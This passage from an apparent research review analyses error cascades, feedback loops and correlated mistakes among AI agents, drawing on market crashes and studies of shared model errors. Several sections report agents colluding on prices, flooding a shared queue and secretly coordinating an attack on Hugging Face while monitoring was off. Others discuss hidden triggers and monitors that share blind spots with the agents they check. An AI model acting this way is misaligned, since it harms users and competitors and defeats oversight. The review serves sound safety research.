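The experiment probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because agents treat their instructions as authoritative. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. In one framework, LangChain, the bare claim reached the final result in at most 3% of runs, compared with at least 85% when they presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. Whether an agent acts on an error can therefore depend heavily on how the error is worded.

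Xie and colleagues also claim that a team becomes harder to correct as it builds on an error. They intervened at three points and found that teams had accumulated 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 polluted rounds of work, from the earliest intervention to the latest. But they counted the rounds before the correction, and that number would rise with delay even if a late correction worked as well as an early one.

Niu, Shu and Zhao came closest to measuring R directly in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026). They arranged six copies of the model grok-4.3 so that each had two, four or five neighbours, planted a false answer in one copy, and counted how many neighbours adopted it.

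| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours who adopted the error, on average | Share of neighbours who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | One third |
| 4 | 1.333 | One third |
| 5 | 1.667 | One third |

The number of adopters rises in proportion to the number of links, as the branching formula predicts. But the experiment's design fixed the one-third share. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and a score of 0.80 for a neighbour's answer, and it always followed the higher score. Two of the six agents had sources that scored below 0.80, so only those two would follow a neighbour. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it does not measure how often agents adopt one another's naturally occurring mistakes.

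An R above 1 does not always mean a large cascade. In 12 of the 36 tasks, Niu and colleagues let the error spread until it stopped. With four or five neighbours per agent, it reached an average of 1.67 of the five other agents. It went no further because the rest had better sources and never adopted it.

An agent can also carry an error from one of its own steps to the next. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model kept a running account, summarised it in a short memory after each step and worked from that memory in the next. With one planted error, about seven of eight later steps were wrong, compared with none without it. A correction at the end repaired at most 19% of the damage, and less in longer chains, because the summaries had dropped the figures needed to recalculate the result. Memories that put the source figures first stayed correctable for longer, until they ran out of space.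 This is a good reason for a shared record to store where each value came from along with the value.

Experiments with planted errors do not show how often cascades start in practice. In AI Village, an invented contact list sent four agents on a four-day search. Nobody had planted that error, but it is a single case.

### Shared pools and other layouts

If all agents read from and write to a shared pool, each error can reach all of them. A shared pool should therefore have a higher R than a layout in which each agent receives information from only a few others. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical AI agents, reports that shared pools are the most vulnerable to cascades and that decentralised teams absorb local errors before they spread.

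The evidence for this statement is weaker than it sounds. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave harmful medical requests to teams of five GPT-4o agents and replaced one agent in each team with a malicious one. An AI evaluator scored the safety of the results in two ways. The two scores fell by 8.7% and 9.6% in the team with a shared pool, compared with 2.6% and 2.7% in the decentralised team. The drops for two other layouts, one with a leader and one with agents in layers, were in between.

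Chen and colleagues did not trace errors from one agent to the next. For the shared pool, the evaluator scored the whole discussion, so the malicious agent could lower the score even if no other agent adopted its errors. The first of the two scores fell by 13.2% with three agents and by 8.8% with six. If errors had been multiplying through the pool, adding agents would probably have made the fall larger. A simpler explanation is that one malicious agent makes up a smaller share of a larger team.

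The main results also come from a single round of discussion, which gives errors little time to spread. After three rounds, the team with a leader did worst, with falls of 17.2% and 18.7%, while the decentralised team still lost only 2% to 3%. The study therefore supports decentralised teams more strongly than it counts against shared pools.

Studies disagree about whether arranging agents in a chain limits the spread of honest mistakes. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions that a team of six GPT-3.5 agents had answered correctly and forced one agent to give a wrong answer. This changed the team's final answer most often when every agent could read all the others, and up to 19% less often in a chain. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration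 with Faulty Agents* (2024), however, accuracy fell most in a chain, by 23.7%, compared with 10.5% in a team of equals and 5.5% in a hierarchy.

The difference may come from how the chain is used. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, every agent saw the original question and could answer it independently. In a production line, where each agent does one step and passes the work on, later agents may have nothing to check that work against. The hierarchy did well in the 2024 study because a senior agent saw several versions of the same work. The branching number, R, can also be misleading for a chain. With one reader per agent, R can never exceed 1, but if each agent passes on nearly every error, errors still reach the end.

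| Study | What went wrong | Layout most affected | Layout least affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | One agent answered wrongly | Everyone reads everyone | Chain |
| *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* | Agents made errors | Chain | Hierarchy |
| Chen and colleagues, one round | One agent was malicious | Shared pool | Decentralised |
| Chen and colleagues, three rounds | One agent was malicious | Team with a leader | Decentralised |

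*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that toxic content spread downstream in every layout it tested. Chains concentrated the toxic content, while layouts with many branches diluted it.

Where an error starts can matter more than how the systems are connected. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which a manager agent communicates with several workers. An error that started with the manager reached every agent. One that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the manager had to accept it before it could spread. A shared record that every system reads is in the same position as the manager, so it deserves the most checking for errors.

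Removing links also limits the spread of correct answers, which travel along the same links as errors. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent the right answer to a question that the team had got wrong, the effect on the final answer was 10.5% greater in the fully connected team than in the chain. Overall accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

Niu and colleagues calculated when a team can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to limit the spread of errors. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours for this vote to be right 90% of the time. If each link adds 0.04 to R, then R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and stays below 1 with up to 24. If each link adds 0.08, R is 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no layout can both reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1.

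This calculation assumes that the agents' answers are independent. Agents with shared blind spots would need more neighbours to reach 90%, and might never reach it. Crossing the threshold also has a smaller effect in a team of this size than the formula suggests. In simulations, the chance that an error reached at least seven agents rose from 4.6% at an R of 0.64 to 19.6% at an R of 1.2.

The calculation also depends on whether adding a link reduces what the other links carry. Niu and colleagues prove that if an agent can send only a limited number of messages and divides them among its neighbours, adding neighbours leaves R unchanged because each link carries less. This may be true of conversations, but it is rarely true of shared records, since another program can usually start reading a stock count without reducing how often the others read it.

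### Checks between systems

A check that catches half of all new errors before anyone reads them halves R, whatever the layout. In the example with 40 readers, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend placing such checks where one part of an AI system relies on another. For example, a planning agent would use a model's output only if the model's confidence was high enough. They do not test the idea, and a confidence check would miss errors that a model makes with high confidence.

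Xie and colleagues tested software that checks each message by splitting it into separate claims. It blocks any claim that contradicts what it has already confirmed and, depending on the settings, looks for outside evidence about the rest. The software kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also favour checks. They compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures and report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents, compared with 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. The independent agents' errors went straight into the combined result because nothing checked them. These agents never exchanged messages, so the larger figure does not measure errors spreading from one agent to another.

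### Nagaraj and Lee's model of agent fleets

A company that runs hundreds of agents on one model faces both failures that share a common cause and failures that cascade from one agent to another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) combines the two in a mathematical model. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, and they borrow much of the mathematics from work on bank failures.

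The model starts with a *common shock*, such as a bad update to the model that all the agents use. Each agent's losses are the sum of its own errors and its share of the shock. Suppose that ordinary errors cost £1 per agent per day on average, and that a shock on one day in 100 costs a further £100 per agent. The average cost is £2 a day. On the worst 5% of days, one in five of which includes a shock, the average is

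£1 + £100 × 0.01/0.05 = £21.

If the £100 losses hit each agent independently, about 1% of a large fleet would suffer one each day, and even the worst days would cost close to £2 per agent. With a common shock, the worst days cost £21 per agent however many agents the company adds. The beta-factor model gives a similar result for spare equipment.

The second part of the model deals with contagion. Agents have random links to one another, and a failure passes along each link with a fixed probability. The average number of links times this probability gives a branching number, which Nagaraj and Lee call β, though it has nothing to do with the β for spare equipment. Below 1, a failure reaches only a handful of agents. Above 1, it may reach a large fraction S of the fleet, where

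S = 1 − e^(−βS).

If β is 2, S is about 0.8, so a failure that starts at a random agent has about an 80% chance of spreading widely. If it does, it reaches about 80% of the fleet.

Dividing the fleet into four separate groups confines the failure to one of them, so it reaches at most 20% of all agents. This figure assumes that each agent still has as many links as before, all within its group. If the company cuts the links between groups without replacing them, each agent loses about three quarters of its links, β falls from 2 to 0.5, and large outbreaks stop.

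The 20% limit applies only if the failure starts in one place. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who can start a failure in every group gets the full 80% again. A bad entry in a record that all four groups read would have the same effect without an attacker, because the record still connects the groups. Running different models can also lower β by making a failure in one agent less likely to spread to another.

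In an extension of the model, agents also respond to one another's behaviour. If each agent adds half of its peers' average losses to its own, every loss given above doubles.

Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and call calibration the central open problem. Their model can therefore show which measures would help under its assumptions, but not how likely a shock is or how much a bank should spend to prevent one.

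### Whether monitoring can replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee's main policy conclusion is that monitoring cannot replace prevention when an agent's actions are irreversible. In their model, monitoring does not reduce the losses from a common shock. A company can reduce them by removing the agents' ability to do the harmful thing or by exposing fewer agents to the shock. Halving the exposure has the same effect as halving the excess risk per exposed agent.

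This follows from Nagaraj and Lee's stated assumption that monitoring acts only after the irreversible action. But some review happens before the action. A bank can hold a large payment until a second person approves it, and CoAgent also holds irreversible actions. If such a review stops 90% of the bad payments during a common shock, it reduces the extra losses by 90%, just as removing the agents' ability to make those payments would. At one point, Nagaraj and Lee allow that controls may have "a probability of averting the action".

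Classifying this kind of review as prevention would make the conclusion true largely by definition. The useful distinction is between checks that run before the action and those that run after it.

Monitoring after the fact can also help if the agents do not all act at once. Suppose a faulty update would lead 1,000 agents to make one bad payment each, spread evenly over an hour. An alarm that stops them after six minutes cannot recover the first 100 payments, but it prevents the other 900. The model leaves out this benefit because all its agents act at the same time.

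Nagaraj and Lee make a stronger case about what happens under stress. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agents may stop 90% of bad payments on an ordinary day but only 20% after a faulty update to that model, and the second figure determines the losses from the shock. Human reviewers may also fall behind when hundreds of agents request approval at once. If a single action would be intolerable, such as deleting the only copy of a database, an alarm that goes off afterwards is too late, even if it quickly stops the other agents.

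## Systems that react to one another through the record

A cascade starts with a mistake, but systems that react to one another can fail together without one. Each program's action changes the record, the others respond to the change, and their responses change it again. Engineers call this a *feedback loop*. Whether the changes die out or keep growing depends mainly on how strongly all the programs together respond to what they read.

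### Five controllers and one stock count

Suppose a warehouse should hold 100 kettles and the record correctly shows 60. A program reads the count at regular intervals and orders half of the shortage each time, and each delivery arrives before the next reading. The program orders 20 kettles, then 10, then 5, and the shortage soon disappears.

Now suppose that five such programs act on the same reading, each unaware of the others. Each orders 20 kettles, so 100 arrive and the warehouse holds 160. Each program then sends back half of the surplus of 60, which removes 150 kettles and leaves 10. At the next step each orders 45, and the warehouse ends up with 235. If n controllers each correct a fraction g of the displayed error, then

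next error = (1 − n × g) × current error.

If five controllers each correct half of the error, the error is multiplied by 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5 at each step. Shortages and surpluses therefore alternate, each 50% larger than the last.

| Controllers | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | The error halves at each step |
| 2 | 0 | The error disappears in one step |
| 3 | −0.5 | The stock overshoots, but by less each time |
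| 4 | −1 | Shortage and surplus alternate for ever |
| 5 | −1.5 | The swings grow |

Like the branching number in a cascade, n × g has a threshold, which is 2 here. A company that adds controllers one at a time gets little warning that it is approaching this threshold, because the second controller is an improvement and the third still works. With five controllers, even an error of one kettle grows to about 58 kettles within ten steps.

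The five programs' orders are perfectly correlated, although none has a faulty reading and each would pass a test alone. The problem is that they all act at the same time. If they took turns, and each read the count after the previous one had corrected it, one round would reduce the error to 1/32 of its original size.

A version check would force the programs to take turns if each correction changed the count directly. It would not help if they ordered from suppliers and the count changed only on delivery, because all five could order before the version number changed. Delay can destabilise even a single program. A program that corrects half of the error also produces growing swings if its readings are three steps old.

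AI agents that maintain live computer services are controllers too. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some companies to let agents respond first when a service breaks, with permission to make repairs. He predicts an incident in which the repairs make things worse and the people who step in have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs. His prediction isn't evidence, but it fits the arithmetic, because someone who joins the repair without stopping the agents adds one more controller.

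### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Financial markets offer better evidence, because many programs there read the same prices and change them by trading. Between 6 and 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value in a week. The losses seemed to be concentrated among funds that chose shares by formula and were supposed to be *market-neutral*. These funds bought the shares that their formulas ranked high and *sold short* those ranked low, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the whole market rose or fell, gains on one set of shares would then largely offset losses on the other.

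Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, propose the following explanation:

1. At least one large fund had to raise cash or reduce its borrowing, so it sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had sold short.
2. Its trades pushed down the prices of the first group and pushed up the prices of the second.
3. Other funds with similar formulas held similar positions, so they lost money on both groups.
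4. Those losses led them to shrink their own positions in the same way, which moved prices further.

The shared record was the list of market prices, and it was accurate because people were trading at those prices. Borrowing made the funds respond strongly to price changes. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own money and holds shares worth £800 million, a ratio of eight to one. If the shares fall by 1%, it loses £8 million. Its remaining £92 million supports holdings of only £736 million at the same ratio, so it has to sell £56 million of shares. If all such funds sell at once, the second fall in prices can be larger than the first. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund with this ratio that used one common formula would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August.

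Without access to the funds' own records, they simulated portfolios based on five well-known formulas, such as one that favours shares with a low price relative to the company's book value, and compared them with records of trades in about 1,500 American shares. Trading was unusually heavy in the shares the formulas ranked highest or lowest, as one would expect if funds were closing such positions. The timing suggests a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of the market until about 1 p.m.

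The worst day came later, on 8 August, and Khandani and Lo think *market makers* contributed to it. These traders normally buy shares that have just fallen and sell shares that have just risen, which steadies prices. A simulated version of this strategy, trading every five minutes, made money in late July but lost a little on 6 and 7 August. On 8 August it lost more than 14 times as much as on either of those days. Khandani and Lo suspect that the early losses had led some high-frequency hedge funds to stop making markets. Unlike official market makers, these funds were free to stop trading when prices moved against them. If they did stop, their reaction to the same prices removed some of the trading that usually damped the loop.

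The spiral ended on Friday 10 August. By the close on Monday, all five simulated portfolios were within 2% of their value on the morning of 8 August. Khandani and Lo suggest this happened because new money came in to buy shares that the selling had made cheap, and because the fund or funds that started the selling had finished. A fund that had reduced its positions on the way down did not recover its losses, because it owned less when prices came back.

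Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative and tentative, and they do not know what started the selling. A company with mortgage losses may have sold shares because they were easy to sell, in which case the shock came from outside. Or several managers may have separately decided to borrow less, each decision prudent by itself, without realising how many others held the same shares.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

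A much faster spiral hit American markets on 6 May 2010. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the findings at length in *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program designed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

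High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts at first. Some traders bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

The program responded to volume, which is a poor measure of how much long-term buyers want because intermediaries also trade with one another. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) describes how a burst of activity makes high-frequency programs trade more, which creates further activity. In an invented example, all other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute. The program's sales settle at about 990 a minute if each contract it sells changes hands only once, and at about 1,640 if each changes hands five times, because the program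 responds to trading that its own sales caused. If each changes hands twelve times, the sales keep growing, so a rule that looks cautious can speed up a sale.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than a set amount, which was six index points for this contract. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

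The timing suggests that the pause stopped the fall in the E-mini, though buyers might have been about to return anyway. Some individual shares and funds connected to the E-mini kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the contract that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders' net buying kept the same relationship to price changes when prices fell, but the slower market makers changed their behaviour. Across all four days, the two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The crash could therefore have happened without any malfunction in the high-frequency programs, and a test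 of their behaviour on the previous three days would have found nothing unusual. The regulators had drawn on an early version of this research, so it does not independently support the official account.

Others dispute how the crash began. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund company's program never placed orders that would trade immediately at prices already on offer, which would make it less likely to have pushed prices down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were of this type. They put more weight on a breakdown of *arbitrage*, the trading that keeps prices in different markets in line. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, they offer what they call suggestive evidence that, after this breakdown, a large seller in one market could reach only the buyers in that market. They add in INSEAD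 Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the shares whose prices first fell out of line were also the first to crash. This fits their theory, but a shortage of buyers could have caused both the misalignment and the crash.

In April 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel. He allegedly made $40 million this way (Peterson 2015, *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*). If his orders did mislead other traders' programs, the record was partly false, and the crash also involved many systems receiving the same faulty input. But the CFTC's head of enforcement said only that Sarao was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that was one of the conditions for the crash.

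These accounts are largely compatible. A big sale, fake orders and a breakdown of arbitrage could all have weakened the market on the same afternoon. The sale of 75,000 contracts was a real shock, so none of the accounts makes the crash purely a case of traders reacting to one another. But other traders' reactions help explain how a sale meant to hedge one company's shares could disrupt hundreds of securities within minutes and leave prices almost unchanged half an hour later.

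### Copies of one model

Unlike traders, who work for different companies and use different programs, agents that run on the same AI model are likely to respond to the same record in much the same way. Anthropic found several examples in the experiments it published in August 2026. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name for their code, several agents in a writing exercise independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a program that simulates light to draw images or a compiler that can translate its own source code. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

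Copies of one model could make identical choices without interacting, so identical choices alone do not show that agents are reacting to one another. They make a feedback loop more dangerous, though, because no agent is likely to hold back when the others act. In a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward.

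In another experiment, the agents' own actions did make a shared record worse. The agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

Each agent can have a reason to send extra requests. Suppose that ten agents each send one request a second to a queue that accepts five a second at random. Each agent gets an average of half a job a second. If one agent sends 30 requests a second, it gets about 3.8 jobs and each of the others gets about 0.13. Once the others copy it, each agent is back to half a job, but the queue receives 300 requests a second. If rejecting requests uses some of the queue's capacity, each agent gets less than it did at the start. Anthropic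 does not report how many jobs its system could have accepted with fewer requests, so it is unclear how much work the flood of requests in its experiment prevented.

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents compete as sellers who all paid the same wholesale price, each told to maximise its own profit. In economists' standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

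Anthropic calls this collusion as well. The mechanism is plausible, because an agent gains little from a price cut that the others will match at once. But competition can also produce equal prices, especially if they are close to cost. Telling the two apart would require comparing the matched prices with the wholesale price and with what the agents charged when they could not see the board.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be copies of Claude, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. Variety would probably reduce duplicate names and projects. It would help less with feedback, because five controllers from five manufacturers still overshoot if each corrects half of the error. The funds that lost money in August 2007 were also separate companies.

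Problems with shared resources also occur in models other than Claude. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks with simulated users, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The problems included agents overriding other users' requests and teams stalling as they grew. These coordination failures are broader than a feedback loop, but they suggest that giving everyone an agent can leave a group worse off even without a market or a contest.

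Large numbers of agents can work through a shared record without failing. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while working through a shared database. They had a common goal, and a computer can check each piece of a formal proof. Agents that compete for a scarce resource on behalf of different users have neither advantage.

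### Misalignment through a shared environment

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, raises a more serious concern about correlated behaviour, which is that a model may pursue harmful goals only in certain contexts. If thousands of copies work in the same environment, such as an AI company's main code repository or a popular website, something there might put them all in such a context at once, affecting far more agents than anyone had planned for. It could be a hidden trigger from training, an association that people do not notice, or an idea that is unusually persuasive to the model.

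Anderson distinguishes this from harmful ideas that pass from agent to agent. In the terms used for the retailer, this starts as a common-cause failure and becomes mutual reaction if the affected agents leave traces, such as comments, files or code changes, that make the same behaviour more likely in agents that read them later. Removing the original trigger would then not be enough to stop the behaviour.

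To justify its model as safe, an AI company might show that the model has no harmful goal that it pursues consistently across situations. Anderson argues that this evidence does not rule out a sudden change in many copies that share one situation. Anderson also recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family, so that the same trigger is less likely to affect both the agents and their monitors.

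The main uncertainty is how many agents a given trigger would affect. Anderson notes that such failures have many possible explanations, which imply different amounts of correlation both among copies of one model and among different models. Agents in the same repository also see different files and have different instructions, so a trigger that affects one may not affect another. An experiment could place the same suspicious feature in some copies of an environment but not in others, keep the agents from communicating, and count how many change their behaviour. Letting them communicate in a second round would show how much they increase one another's misbehaviour.

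In 2026, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson thinks the agents that found one another were probably already looking for ways to cheat on their task, so the group may have encouraged them more than it changed them. The incident therefore does not establish that a shared environment can corrupt agents that would otherwise behave well. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The evidence on ideas that spread between agents is also unsettled. Anderson cites one study that found the risk easy to reduce at present, but suspects that realistic examples may be hard to simulate.

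### Limits, delays, halts and protocols

The most direct way to stabilize a feedback loop is to weaken each system's response. If each of the five stock controllers corrected a tenth of the error instead of half, together they would correct half, and the error would shrink as it does with one controller. But the limit on each system has to depend on how many systems there are. With 25 controllers that each correct a tenth, the multiplier is −1.5 again. A limit on the total correction is safer, but someone has to be able to enforce it on every system and decide how to divide it among them.

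A limit should also not depend on something that the systems themselves increase. The mutual fund company's program in 2010 limited its trading to 9% of recent volume, but volume rises when prices fall quickly. A fixed number of contracts per minute, or an instruction to stop below a certain price, would not have depended on volume, but the company would have remained exposed to a fall for longer.

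*Random delay* makes systems less likely to act together. Suppose each of the five stock controllers acts at any given step with a probability of one in five. On average, one of them acts per step. The error grows only when all five act together, which happens on average once in 3,125 steps. The controllers respond somewhat more slowly, because none of them acts on about a third of the steps. The delays should come from a random-number generator. If copies of one model each choose a delay that seems arbitrary, many may choose the same one, as they did with the branch name.

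Delay helps little when everyone has to move in the same direction. The funds in August 2007 had several days to sell, but they were all trying to sell the same shares. Trading halts have the same limitation. The stock market closed every night that week, and the losses continued the next day because there still wasn't enough money from buyers. In 2010 a five-second pause seems to have been enough, because potential buyers existed and needed a moment to respond. Some shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered, which suggests that a halt may also need to cover every market or record that the same systems connect.

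With agreed protocols, systems can take turns instead of guessing what the others will do. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents settle on common rules, but says success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives and on the model's willingness to cooperate. Paliskara and colleagues found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. For group food orders, they blocked each agent from ordering until it had read its messages. This fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task without the block.

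Agents can use a coordination channel to collude. A forum that helps them share a job queue could also help them agree on minimum prices. Often, though, agents can coordinate without messaging one another. If a queue gives each job a number and an expected starting time, they have no reason to keep asking when their jobs will start. If they do need a channel, its owner can restrict it to certain subjects and keep a record for outsiders to inspect.

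The case for a private channel is much weaker for competing sellers. Closing it may not stop them from matching prices, however, since Anthropic's agents did so through the public board. Hiding the board from sellers' agents would be hard, because customers need it to find the lowest price and a seller's agent can read whatever a customer can.

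## Measuring how often different AI models make the same mistakes

Companies worried that many copies of one AI model will fail together can mix models from different makers. How much this helps depends on how often those models make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this by giving many models the same questions and comparing the answers. Their conclusions differ, mainly because they disagree about how often models with nothing in common would give the same answers anyway.

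### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly using answers collected by two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's Helm leaderboard had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

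When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for models that pick one of the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. The models that companies most want to use may therefore be the least effective as backups for one another.

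Part of that trend could come from mistakes in the tests. If the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions, two fifths of the recorded mistakes of a model with 95% accuracy may come from the key, and any other strong model will make the same ones. For a model with 50% accuracy, the key accounts for at most one mistake in 25. The effect may be small in practice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found possible errors in 5.5% of its answer key. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

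Random picking is also a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who get the capital of Australia wrong usually say Sydney, without copying one another. If three quarters of wrong answers go to one tempting option and the rest are split equally between two others, two independent models that are both wrong will give the same answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for Helm.

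The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment. They had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen at random. But some applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and 20 careful employers working independently would have turned them down too.

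### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. An older measure, *error consistency*, corrects for this. It counts the questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Independent models with accuracies A and B do this with probability

expected agreement = AB + (1 − A)(1 − B),

which is 82% if both have an accuracy of 90%, but only 50% if both have an accuracy of 50%. Error consistency is then

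(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which keeps the second formula but changes what goes into it. Observed agreement becomes the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement for questions with k options becomes

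AB + (1 − A)(1 − B)/(k − 1),

where A and B are now the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option.

CAPA therefore treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 90% on questions with four options, always assign 100% probability to one option, and are both wrong on 5% of questions. Their error consistency is 0.44 whatever wrong answers they give, but their CAPA is 0.46 if their wrong answers always match and 0.20 if they never do. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives the correct option 51% and a wrong option 49%, and another gives the reverse, their predictions are nearly the same, but error consistency counts one as right and the other as wrong.

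Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore miss the mistakes that both make.

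### Shared mistakes or hard questions

CAPA assumes that an independent model is as likely to fail on one question as on any other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that this assumption largely determines the result. (Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) They call an assumption about how independent models behave a *null model*, and show how much the result changes when the null model accounts for each question's difficulty.

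Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, and on any given question they succeed or fail independently. Each has an overall accuracy of 70%, so the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, counting questions that both get right or both get wrong, is 58%. They actually agree on 70.5% of questions, which gives an error consistency of 0.30, although the models have nothing in common except the test. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function describes the same effect in programs.

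To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues use *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i two numbers, aᵢ and dᵢ:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts any number into a probability. A question with a low dᵢ is hard for every model, and one with a high aᵢ separates strong models sharply from weak ones. Jo and colleagues estimate all these numbers from the models' answers. They treat each answer option as a separate item, so the null model also accounts for tempting wrong answers like Sydney.

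They then compare each result with its predicted probability. If a model has a 20% chance of success, the difference, or *residual*, is 0.8 when it succeeds and −0.2 when it fails. The *residual correlation* of two models measures whether their residuals rise and fall together across questions. This correlation is about zero if only ability and difficulty link the models' results.

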